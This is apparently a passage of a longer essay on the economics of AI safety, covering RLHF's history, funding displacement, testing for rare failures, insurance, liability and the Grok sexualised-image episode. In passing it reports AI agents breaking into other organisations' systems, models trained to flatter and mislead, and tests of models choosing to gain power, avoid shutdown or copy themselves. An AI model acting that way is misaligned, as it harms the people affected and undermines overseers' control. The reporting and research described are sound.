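A framework sets out procedures that a company promises to follow, and a company can write one without doing much research. The Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. This grade covers technical research, strategy, internal monitoring and support for outside researchers. The Institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks and may set a high standard, but its reviewers gave the leading companies better marks for publishing information.

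Regulation doesn't explain the differences between companies very well. Mistral came last overall even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules. Founders' beliefs probably matter, as does having enough money to employ researchers whose work brings in no revenue. Strauss and colleagues attribute part of companies' focus on alignment to a long-standing belief among researchers that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

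The companies may be becoming more alike. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a 2026 analysis of 378 publications, estimated that the share devoted to safety had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen at Anthropic. We would expect this if commercial pressure were gradually outweighing founders' convictions. But a language model classified the publications from their titles alone, and Anthropic's share could have fallen because its product teams published more.

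### How a safety method became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research and became a standard part of commercial AI. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, wanted to train systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. In their method, a person looks at two attempts at a task and picks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each attempt a score r, so that the predicted chance of a person preferring attempt A to attempt B is

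e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to produce high-scoring attempts. The researchers used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The method's commercial value became clear in 2022, when OpenAI applied it to the company's language model GPT-3. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI had also trained the smaller model on example answers written by people, so feedback was not the only cause. ChatGPT, released later that year, used a similar method.

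Critics argue that this work made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano defended it in a 2023 post, arguing that researchers could not make much progress on harder problems, such as supervising a system whose work people cannot check, until the basic method existed. He also thought that it had added little to companies' revenue at first, because simpler methods worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. Holding it back, he argued, might have hidden how capable the models already were and led to a more sudden jump later.

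If companies would have developed the method anyway, the cases for and against the research are both weaker. If they would have built it a year later, for example, the researchers brought forward both the extra profits and the extra safety by about a year. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how the researchers used the year.

It is also hard to say how much safer the method made AI. The method made chatbots less likely to insult users or explain how to commit crimes, but it can also teach them to flatter and mislead. This weakness matters more as systems take on work that people cannot judge.

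Researchers have proposed ways around the problem, such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour methods that are ready to use over speculative ones like debate. The 31 papers on human feedback are therefore weak evidence that companies are working hard on supervising systems more capable than people.

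Safety and capability are hard to separate in measurements too. In a 2024 paper, Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. On several popular safety benchmarks, more capable models scored better, so a company could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which the paper called safetywashing. On others, including a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability does not solve. The benchmarks that improve with capability may still measure something valuable, such as truthfulness, but companies have good reason to improve those scores without outside help.

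### Does outside money replace company money?

If companies would fund a piece of safety research anyway, a charity that pays for it may achieve nothing. This reasoning applies if a company spends on safety until another dollar there would earn it no more than another dollar spent on capability. Suppose a lab would spend $50 million on stopping its model from making up rules, and a charity gives a university $10 million to do part of the same work. The lab cuts its spending to $40 million. The model is no more reliable, and the lab has $10 million to spend on something else, perhaps on speeding up its capability work.

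By September 2026 supporters could add that the Hugging Face break-in had given companies stronger commercial reasons to fund safety, so outside money would displace more of their spending. The argument does not apply to research without commercial value, because companies spend nothing on it that they could cut. For example, if only 60% of the university's results are useful for the product, the lab saves at most $6 million, and the other $4 million pays for work the lab would not have funded.

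In Tsoy's model, deployers add safety data only until they reach a target. Tsoy does not consider charity, but under the model's assumptions, donated data would only replace what companies would otherwise collect, until there was enough to exceed that target. Every extra example beyond that point would make products safer.

Discoveries work differently, because they can reduce accidents even if companies respond by taking less care. If a university discovered how to double the effect of the refund-agent vendor's spending on care, the vendor would spend less, but the number of invented promises would still fall from 50 a month to about 35. Similarly, in Gan's race model, faster development cancelled only about a third of the benefit of better safety research. Both results are calculated from assumed formulas, and the displacement argument includes no data on how companies respond to grants.

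Companies also may not know what they would gain from a line of research, especially in its early years. Few people could have predicted in 2017 how much human feedback would be worth to companies. An outside funder can bring such research forward by several years, which could matter if dangerous systems arrive in the meantime. Funders gain much less by paying for work that a company would probably publish within a few months.

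*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said that safety research should have more priority. When the question's examples included frequent, less serious failures such as biased decisions, about the same share wanted more priority, but fewer chose "much more". Respondents may have thought companies already had reason to fix everyday failures, or considered those failures less important.

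Safety research can also displace other effort by preventing visible failures. Such failures alarm companies, governments and the public, who then demand more safety, so preventing them reduces the pressure for further work. If the most dangerous faults are still hidden, fixing the visible ones could leave everyone too confident. On this view, donors should prefer ambitious long-term research, or policy work that prepares governments to act after an accident.

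But visible failures also hurt people, and an alarmed company may fix only the fault that made the news. Leaving known faults in place would be a gamble that the resulting accidents would be serious enough to change policy but not to do lasting damage.

If companies release a system as soon as it is reliable enough for them, as Critch assumed, safety research could do harm. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that developers accept more risk than is good for society. Suppose a lab will release a system if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 5%, but society would benefit from the release only if the chance were below 1%. Research that reduces the risk from 8% to 4% would then lead to a release that should not happen. If the lab would have released the system at 8% anyway, the same research halves the risk.

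## Can buyers and insurers price failures that almost never happen?

Buyers will not pay to prevent a failure they have never seen and cannot test for, even if its expected cost is high. Insurers have priced some rare disasters well, but at the end of 2025 they mostly covered small AI accidents and excluded catastrophes. AI companies would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

### How long would a buyer have to test?

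Suppose a bank uses an agent to maintain its software, and once in a billion sessions the agent destroys records, costing the bank $10 billion. The fault costs an average of $10 a session, so the bank should be willing to pay up to $10 more per session for an agent without it. But a bank that runs 100,000 sessions a year has only a 0.01% chance of seeing the failure in any given year.

If a system fails with probability p in each session, and sessions are independent, the chance of n sessions without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n clean sessions, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, the bank would need about 3 billion clean sessions, or 30,000 years of normal use. One clean year shows only that the rate is below 3 in 100,000, and at that rate the fault would cost an average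 of $300,000 a session.

A provider sees far more sessions than any of its customers. If it handles a billion sessions a year, it could collect the evidence in three years, but few models stay in wide use that long. And if the fault is real, the provider should expect about one $10 billion failure a year while it collects the evidence.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet would need about two months without an injury to show that it injured people no more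 often than human drivers.

Mild failures can therefore provide early evidence about severe ones if both have the same causes. This is plausible for cars, since a misjudged turn may bruise one person and kill another. It is less plausible for the bank's agent, which could go years without making small mistakes and still have the fault that destroys records.

### Can good engineering replace testing?

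Engineers faced this problem in aircraft and railways long before AI companies did. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 airliners would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

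They asked what a tester who knows nothing else about a program should conclude after t₀ hours without a failure. On their assumptions, the chance of another t clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the tester should give even odds that it will run another 1,000, and odds of about one in a million that it will run another billion. To give even odds on another billion hours, the tester would first need to see a billion hours without a failure, which would take more than 110,000 years on one machine.

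A tester with good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons and little from the test. Littlewood and Strigini examined several possible reasons and found each too weak:

- The developer has a good record. If a method has worked in all n previous projects, and the tester began with no opinion of it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is only 92%.
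- Several teams wrote separate versions, and the system compares their outputs. This helps less than one might expect, because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Companies that use one AI model to check another may have the same problem.
- Someone has proved mathematically that the design is correct. The proof may contain a mistake, and it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

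Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns, because common faults show up first. In one control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the testing needed to reach the 40th failure took 22 times as long as the program could then run, on average, before failing again. By the 130th failure, the ratio was 70. A repair can introduce a new fault, so a program's clean record before a repair is weaker evidence about the program afterwards. An AI provider that replaces its model every few months has the same problem with each new version.

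Very reliable software exists. American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, but the evidence came from running a great many copies. Engineers have not found another way to demonstrate such reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommended statistical testing for software but accepted that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

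### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

Testers can learn more from a language model than from a program that either works or fails. The same prompt can produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one the next time, so a tester can measure how likely each prompt is to produce a dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used these measurements to predict failures that their tests had not yet produced.

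They estimated each test prompt's chance of producing a bad answer and looked at how the highest chance grew as they added prompts. The logarithm of that chance shrinks at a steady rate each time the number of prompts multiplies by ten. The figures below are invented to show the pattern:

| Number of prompts | Highest chance of a bad answer from any one prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
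| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |

The logarithm shrinks by a third between the first two rows, from six zeros to four, and the forecast assumes that it shrinks by another third in each later row. A developer could test 1,000 prompts, see no bad answers, and still learn that 100,000 prompts will probably include one that produces a bad answer about once in 60 attempts. This example uses two points, but the real method fits a line to the ten riskiest prompts.

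Jones and colleagues tested a method for forecasting rare failures on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

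The researchers also tested behaviour closer to an accident, by asking whether a model would choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave the model different jobs and personalities, and looked for those that made it choose badly. When the smaller test had found no instructions that made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average. The questions were multiple-choice, though, and a model may behave differently when it can act freely.

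These results are evidence that people can learn about a rare failure without waiting for it to happen, but they do not yet give a buyer a usable price. Jones and colleagues forecast at most about a thousandfold beyond their test samples, whereas the bank would need to forecast a millionfold from a test of 1,000 sessions. When they forecast the chance that a particular harmful answer would appear at least once, they were typically off by a factor of 20. With an error that large, a fault that costs $10 a session could appear to cost 50 cents or $200.

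The method also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones, an assumption that fails when customers find new uses for a model or attackers adapt. And testers have to specify the behaviour in advance, so they won't measure how close the agent comes to destroying the bank's records in a way nobody has thought of.

### When the damage exceeds what the company owns

Even a company that knew the odds might spend too little on safety, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Steven Shavell analysed this in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a safety programme would halve that chance. The programme is worth $5 billion a year to society (0.5% of $1 trillion) but only $250 million a year to the company (0.5% of $50 billion). If it costs $1 billion a year, the company will turn it down.

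Evidence from the Texas oil and gas industry suggests that firms respond to this limit. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a rule there that made it harder for producers to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. After the rule took effect, small firms did less environmental damage and produced less, while most large firms did not change, presumably because they already had enough to lose.

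The largest AI developers are closer to large oil firms than to small ones in their ability to pay for an accident. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout used finances from early 2025 to conclude that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay for a $20 billion accident, that many start-ups could not, and that OpenAI was a borderline case. Investors then valued OpenAI at $300 billion, but in September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A $20 billion bill now looks less likely to ruin it. But a valuation rests on expected profits, which a serious accident would reduce just when the company needed to raise money.

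Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem, guessing that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Trout puts more weight on the race for market share, the founders' overconfidence, and the benefit rivals get from a company's safety research. That seems right for a $20 billion accident, but for a $1 trillion accident, limited assets would still matter to all but the richest companies.

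Developers would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, which gives them some reason to be careful. A company that was certain its next model would cause a disaster would probably not release it. But the $250 million in the example already includes everything the company's owners could lose financially. Adding their own safety and their families' would increase the figure, but it would still leave out most of the people at risk. An executive might accept a small chance of dying for a large chance of wealth and influence, and expose people who would gain neither to the same risk.

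A developer may also underestimate the risk. If it believes the chance of disaster is 0.1% a year when it is really 1%, it will value the safety programme at $25 million instead of $250 million. Making the company pay for more of the harm would not correct its estimate, and a company that expected no disasters would ignore even unlimited liability. Research showing how likely the accident is would help in both cases, but the company has little reason to fund research into a danger it does not believe in.

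### When one company's accident hurts the whole industry

An AI company can show a customer that its model does a job a rival's model can't. Showing that its model is less likely to blackmail the customer is much harder, because neither model is likely to do so during a demonstration. After a serious accident at one company, buyers might therefore avoid the whole industry instead of switching suppliers.

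Suppose four AI companies have equal shares of a market, and a serious accident at any of them would cost each company $5 billion in sales. Research that cuts one company's chance of causing the accident by two percentage points is worth $400 million to the industry but only $100 million to that company. If the company publishes the research and its three rivals reduce their risk by the same amount, it gains another $300 million, three times what it gains from its own use of the research.

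This predicts that companies will share safety research more freely than capability research but do too little safety research, since each hopes to benefit from the others' spending. It applies best to research on rare failures. Research that stops a model from refusing harmless requests also counts as safety work, but customers notice the improvement at once, so a company has good reason to keep its methods secret. If buyers blamed only the company that caused an accident and moved to its rivals, each company would have more reason to do research on rare failures and less reason to share it.

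OpenAI's reported revenue kept growing after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It might take a much worse accident to drive buyers away from the industry, but no AI accident has yet been bad enough to test this.

The nuclear industry has had such accidents. Trout describes how American power companies realised after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 that a careless operator could ruin them all. They set up an institute that inspects plants, collects good practices and grades operators. The industry's mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, made membership a condition of cover and later used the inspections to set premiums. Safety improved across the industry.

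But sharing a reputation also gave the companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. The institute also relied on the federal regulator, which could revoke licences. In one case it got two executives at a power company removed by passing damaging information to the regulator.

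The nuclear industry formed its own industry body only after a disaster, although Congress had already made plant owners share the cost of large accidents. AI companies have the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go before it plays the same role. Goodwill would not be enough, because the more companies decide independently whether a system is safe, the more likely it is that at least one gets it wrong. If ten well-meaning companies each had an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one would make that mistake would be about 40%.

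### Can insurers price what buyers cannot?

An insurer can study a danger on behalf of many customers and charge careful ones less. For example, as premiums rose in areas prone to natural disasters, owners of commercial property installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), who give this example in *AI Governance through Markets*, hope that AI insurance can encourage safer development in a similar way.

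Their formula for the value of an AI investment, E − λσ, shows why buyers might want insurance. E is the expected return, σ is its standard deviation, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. The bank's rare fault lowers its expected return by $1 million a year, but the standard deviation of the loss is about $100 million. If λ is 0.1, the fault lowers the value of the agent by $11 million a year. An insurer with many unrelated risks could cover this one for $3 million, and both sides would gain. The insurer would then have a reason to prefer agents without the fault.

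This works only if the bank and the insurer know roughly how likely the failure is. An insurer can inspect a roof and has records of how similar roofs survived storms. Tomei and colleagues point out that an insurer cannot easily see how an AI model works. Many companies also rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, and the insurer could no longer count on premiums from customers without claims to pay for the losses of the others.

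Insurers have nonetheless estimated the risk of some rare disasters better than governments did. Trout cites a 1981 study of nuclear insurance, in which premiums implied that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and later accident data showed that the insurers were closer.

Insurers do much worse with dangers they have not thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. They lost $32.5 billion and then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover as before. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had always planned for epidemics. Business-interruption insurers had not expected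 long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout notes in their defence that governments and markets had not foreseen these losses either.

AI seems to fall between nuclear power and terrorism before 2001. Experts have described many ways AI might cause a disaster, so insurers know the danger may exist. But by 1981 nuclear insurers had covered similar reactors for over two decades, whereas an AI insurer would have to estimate the risk of a model that was released a few months ago and that its customer may soon replace.

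### What insurers covered and excluded

When Trout wrote in December 2025, brokers expected existing policies to cover most AI accidents to date, such as losses from facts invented by AI. Many policies didn't mention AI, and courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. Insurers were responding by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared generative AI exclusions that insurers could add from January 2026.

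Start-ups such as Armilla and established insurers such as Munich Re have begun to sell policies specifically for AI, which cover small and medium-sized accidents that affect customers. These policies may help a reliable vendor prove its quality, since an insurer loses money if it vouches for a bad product, but they cover failures that buyers already have some reason to pay to avoid.

Catastrophes were largely uninsured. Existing policies almost always excluded war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure such as power grids. They also limited the payment for any single mistake. For example, if one error led 50 groups of customers to sue, a policy with a $5 million limit per claim would pay only $5 million in total.

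Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies and learning from the claims. They can't wait for claims from catastrophes, so they tend not to cover them unless a government intervenes. Early American nuclear plants couldn't get enough cover until Congress intervened in 1957. Insurers told Trout that they might offer AI developers a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at a yearly price of 6–10% of the maximum payment. Trout expected most of them to refuse to cover more than $500 million.

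Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Suppose the law required the $50 billion company in the earlier example to buy that much on top of its own assets, and the insurer cut the premium by the full drop in its expected payout whenever the risk fell. Halving the risk would then save the company another $100 million a year. Its total gain would rise from $250 million to $350 million, or 7% of the $5 billion gain to society. If the accident cost $70 billion, however, the company's gain under the same policy would equal society's.

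Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds could let insurers cover larger losses. Investors in these bonds receive interest and lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the insurer doesn't need to hold all the money. But investors would still need an estimate of the risk, and the event named in the bond may not match the losses that occur.

Insurers may not reward care very precisely. Cyber insurers often set premiums by a company's size and industry because they can't judge how well it protects itself. An AI developer whose premiums were set this way might release fewer products, but it would save little by making them safer. Insurers can instead refuse cover to companies that lack particular protections, as cyber insurers do with customers that don't require a second form of identification at login. This can get companies to adopt known precautions, but it does little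 to find new ones.

### Would insurers pay for accident research?

American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Crashes are common enough for the insurers to see which designs reduce claims, which would be harder with AI failures that almost never happen. Competing AI insurers would also struggle to keep the benefit of their research, since a rival could offer a lower price to a customer that had already become safer.

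Trout therefore proposes a law requiring the few most advanced AI developers to insure themselves against specified catastrophes for at least about $2 billion each. The law would bar them from using insurers they own individually, which Trout expects would push them to form a mutual like the nuclear industry's. Because the mutual would cover all of them, research it paid for would benefit its own policyholders instead of a competitor's. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, though the start-up did not fund the article.

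One insurer for the whole industry might also discourage research. If courts hold a company responsible only when it falls below normal industry practice, a discovery that raises normal practice makes every other policyholder easier to sue. The insurer might therefore prefer that standards stay the same. Trout favours making companies pay for specified accidents whether or not they were careless, which would remove this problem.

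Trout's plan would also need a law requiring companies to buy this cover, because they had not bought it voluntarily and insurers were not offering it. The insurer could then fund research that neither buyers nor developers would pay for, but the money would come from legally required premiums, not from customers' demand for reliable products.

Audits require less from insurers and may be easier to introduce. Tomei and colleagues argue that an outside auditor can examine information that a company won't publish, and tell customers and investors whether the company's claims are true. An auditor could check that the bank's vendor had looked for rare failures and limited what the agent can delete. No audit could show that the agent fails less than once in a billion sessions, but limiting its access to records would reduce the damage whatever the failure rate. Tomei and colleagues do not claim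 that market forces alone can protect society.

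## Who pays when someone other than the customer is hurt?

A company has a commercial reason to prevent harm to outsiders only if lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity make it bear some of the cost. How much it bears depends largely on whether anyone notices the harm and can trace it to a product. In 2026 xAI restricted a popular image feature only after governments intervened. OpenAI and Anthropic paused valuable work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, although few of their customers had lost anything.

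### How much of the harm comes back?

Suppose the retailer's agent sometimes gives callers the home address of someone who once received a gift from the shop. Each leak costs the retailer $10 in staff time and costs that person $150. If the vendor spends nothing on prevention, there are 200 leaks a month. Spending reduces leaks as it reduced invented refund promises earlier, so $500 a month cuts them to 100, $1,500 to 50 and $3,500 to 25.

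If a share s of the outsiders' losses comes back to the retailer or its vendor, the most profitable level of care is the one that minimises

spending on care + leaks × ($10 + s × $150)

| Share that comes back | Monthly spending on care | Leaks a month | Outsiders' losses | Total cost of care and leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500 | 100 | $15,000 | $16,500 |
| 20% | $1,500 | 50 | $7,500 | $9,500 |
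| 50% | $2,400 | 34 | $5,100 | $7,900 |
| 100% | $3,500 | 25 | $3,750 | $7,500 |

Outsiders get some protection even when they recover none of their losses, because leaks also waste the retailer's time. Letting them recover the first 20% achieves more than three-quarters of the possible improvement, so weak liability is much better than none. But even 20% may be hard to reach. If one victim in three finds out how the caller got the address, and those victims recover 60% of their losses, victims as a whole recover only 20%.

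The share can also exceed 100%. Cruise lost its Californian permits, and eventually its robotaxi business, after an accident that injured one pedestrian.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes harm to outsiders as a typical market failure. Companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. Governments that see AI as strategically important may face the same trade-off between speed and safety as competing companies. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate how much safety work companies neglect for these reasons. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report found little evidence on how well these work over time.

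### Car ratings that left out pedestrians

Car buyers have long had better information about their own safety than about the safety of people they might hit. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began rating cars for safety in 1978. According to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024), the ratings have focused largely on people inside the car. Between 2001 and 2021, annual deaths among people in passenger vehicles fell by 18%, from 32,043 to 26,325, while pedestrian deaths rose by 51%, from 4,901 to 7,388.

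The ratings are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since larger vehicles and distracted drivers may also have contributed. But a carmaker could earn five stars without doing anything to protect pedestrians.

Congress, rather than buyers, forced the change by passing a law in 2021 that required NHTSA to add information about pedestrian safety, which European ratings already included. NHTSA planned to start with 2026 models, but Claims Journal (2025) reported that the agency waited until the 2027 models after carmakers asked for more time. The first results came out in September 2026, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* says that 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed.

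The new assessment is pass or fail. Manufacturers send in their own results, and NHTSA checks a selection of cars. If a manufacturer sends nothing, buyers see "not submitted" instead of a failing mark.

Even well-informed buyers don't bear the loss when a pedestrian is injured. Some buyers will care anyway, perhaps because their children walk to school, but others will pay only for their own protection. A legal requirement avoids this problem. The United States has adopted one for automatic braking that detects pedestrians, though NHTSA has proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from 2029 to 2031, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*.

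AI benchmarks can have the same gap. AA-Omniscience, for example, counts false answers, which matter to the person asking, but does not measure how much a false answer hurts the person it is about.

### When professionals use AI for their clients

A patient can suffer because a doctor trusted a hallucination, even though the patient never chose the AI system. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a paper from a conference in Toulouse, modelled who should be liable in such cases. The model works as follows:

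1. An AI company decides how much to spend on making its system reliable and sets a price. Buyers see the price but not the spending.
2. A professional decides whether to buy the system.
3. The system recommends either a safe option, such as an established drug, or a risky one, such as surgery. A reliable answer is always correct, whereas a hallucination is right only half the time.
4. The professional may pay to check the answer. A check catches a hallucination with probability m.
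5. The professional chooses. If the risky option goes wrong, the client suffers harm H and the professional's reputation suffers too.

Suppose the risky option is harmful with probability q and the system is reliable with probability r. If the professional follows every recommendation without checking, the chance of harm is q(1 − r)/2, because harm occurs only if the risky option is harmful, the system hallucinates, and the hallucination favours the risky option, as half of hallucinations do.

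A professional who is liable bears the client's loss, and so checks the AI's output whenever the benefit to society exceeds the cost. But the AI company spends nothing on making its product more reliable, because buyers can't see the improvement and won't pay more for it.

If the AI company is liable, it does invest, because each hallucination it prevents reduces the damages it expects to pay. The professional then has less reason to be careful. In an example from De Chiara and colleagues, q is 0.3, H is 20 and a check catches 80% of hallucinations. Under their formulas, a liable professional would check recommendations to take the risky option if the system's reliability was between about 14% and 89%. If the AI company was liable, the professional would never check.

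So the better rule depends on how good the technology already is. In the same illustration, making the professional liable works better when existing technology is between 14% and about 65% reliable. At 65%, a liable AI company would raise reliability to about 76%, which is just enough to make up for the lost checks. When existing technology is more reliable than that 65%, making the company liable works better. For choices where the risky option is usually safe enough to take anyway, making the company liable is always better, because the professional behaves the same way under both rules.

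Skilled professionals can also weaken the AI company's incentive to prevent hallucinations. If the company is liable but a professional still checks the output to protect their own reputation, and catches 80% of hallucinations, the company gains 80% less from preventing each one.

One compromise would make the AI company pay only if the professional had checked the answer. This encourages checking, sometimes more than is useful, and a court would need proof of the check. If neither is liable, the professional is careless and the AI company invests nothing.

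These problems largely disappear if buyers can see how reliable the system is. A liable professional would then pay more for a better system, and both sides would take the right amount of care. This fits the market argument well, since the law makes the buyer responsible for the client's loss, and the buyer's demand gives the provider a reason to make the system reliable. Tsoy found that moving liability between deployers and providers changes only the fee, because deployers in Tsoy's model know how much the provider has invested in safety.

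De Chiara and colleagues did not test their predictions on data, and their model leaves out repeat business. The AI company in the model makes one sale to one professional, so it has no future customers to lose if its system turns out to be unreliable. A real company can lose future customers, which gives it some incentive to invest in reliability even when it isn't liable.

One example is a New York lawyer who used ChatGPT in 2023. His client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart. The lawyer's firm gave the court several precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined the firm and two of its lawyers $5,000 and dismissed Mata's claim because he had brought it too late. The judge pointed out that invented cases can deprive a client of arguments based on real ones, and that the other side wastes money exposing them.

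Mata might well have lost anyway, so it is hard to say how much the hallucinations harmed him. But the lawyers paid the fine. OpenAI was not a party to the case and would lose money only if lawyers became less willing to pay for ChatGPT.

### Provider or deployer?

The law often leaves it unclear which company should pay. Bengio and colleagues note that victims may struggle to connect harm to a particular design choice, especially since companies keep many details private. Responsibility may be divided among the model's developer, the company that built the application, the company that deployed it and the user. It is even harder to assign when agents work with less human oversight.

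If the retailer's agent leaks an address, the retailer can blame its vendor for weak controls, the vendor can blame the provider's model, and the provider can say that neither should have given the agent access to addresses. The victim may not be able to afford to sue even one of them.

De Chiara and colleagues explain that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI, and that an injured person does not have to prove that the producer was careless. But the EU withdrew a broader AI Liability Directive, which would have presumed operators were at fault for many kinds of damage. In the United States, it is unclear whether a law that protects online platforms from liability for other people's content also covers false statements a model generates.

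Customers sometimes make providers accept liability by contract. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if copyright holders sued them over material from its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise may attract customers and also commit Microsoft to preventing infringement, since it will have to pay for failures. Here competition for customers also protects writers, artists and programmers outside the contract, but only because copyright law allowed them to sue the customers.

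### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot Grok to remove the clothes from photographs of women. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X, so there was no separate deployer to share the blame. This was misuse rather than an accident, because the users intended to make these images, but it is a clear case of customers wanting something that hurts other people.

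The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, studied a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced in 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 65% of the sample was sexualised, which implies about 3 million images in total. The group estimated that about 23,000 of these showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It did not check whether the people shown had consented, so these totals are not counts of victims. In PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn pointed out that victims did not need to use X, because anyone could post a photograph of someone who had no account.

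Unlike the leaked addresses, these images benefited the company's customers. Suppose an image brings in $1 of extra business and does $100 of harm to the person it shows. The company makes money from the feature unless it bears more than 1% of the cost of that harm.

On 6 January, X's head of product said that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the platform's history, according to a press article in a record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). He did not mention the images, and other events could have contributed to the traffic.

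Former staff described a company trying hard to increase use. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reported that Musk championed a new measure, "user active seconds". According to heise online's *Media report* on the same investigation, safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI's own safety team had only two or three members.

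The company first responded on 9 January by limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that critics called this insulting and ineffective. The limit probably reduced the number of images, but it also made the feature a benefit of a paid subscription.

The British media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. Tech Digest's *Grok AI Blocks Sexualised Images of Real People as Regulatory Pressure Mounts* reports that the announcement came hours after California disclosed its own investigation.

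The form of the restrictions also suggests that governments were the main cause. Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools* quotes the company as saying that some of them applied only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". If xAI had been responding mainly to disgusted customers, it would have had little reason to vary the restrictions according to each country's laws. Ofcom could also fine X up to 10% of its global revenue. Publicity still mattered, because regulators might have acted more slowly without it.

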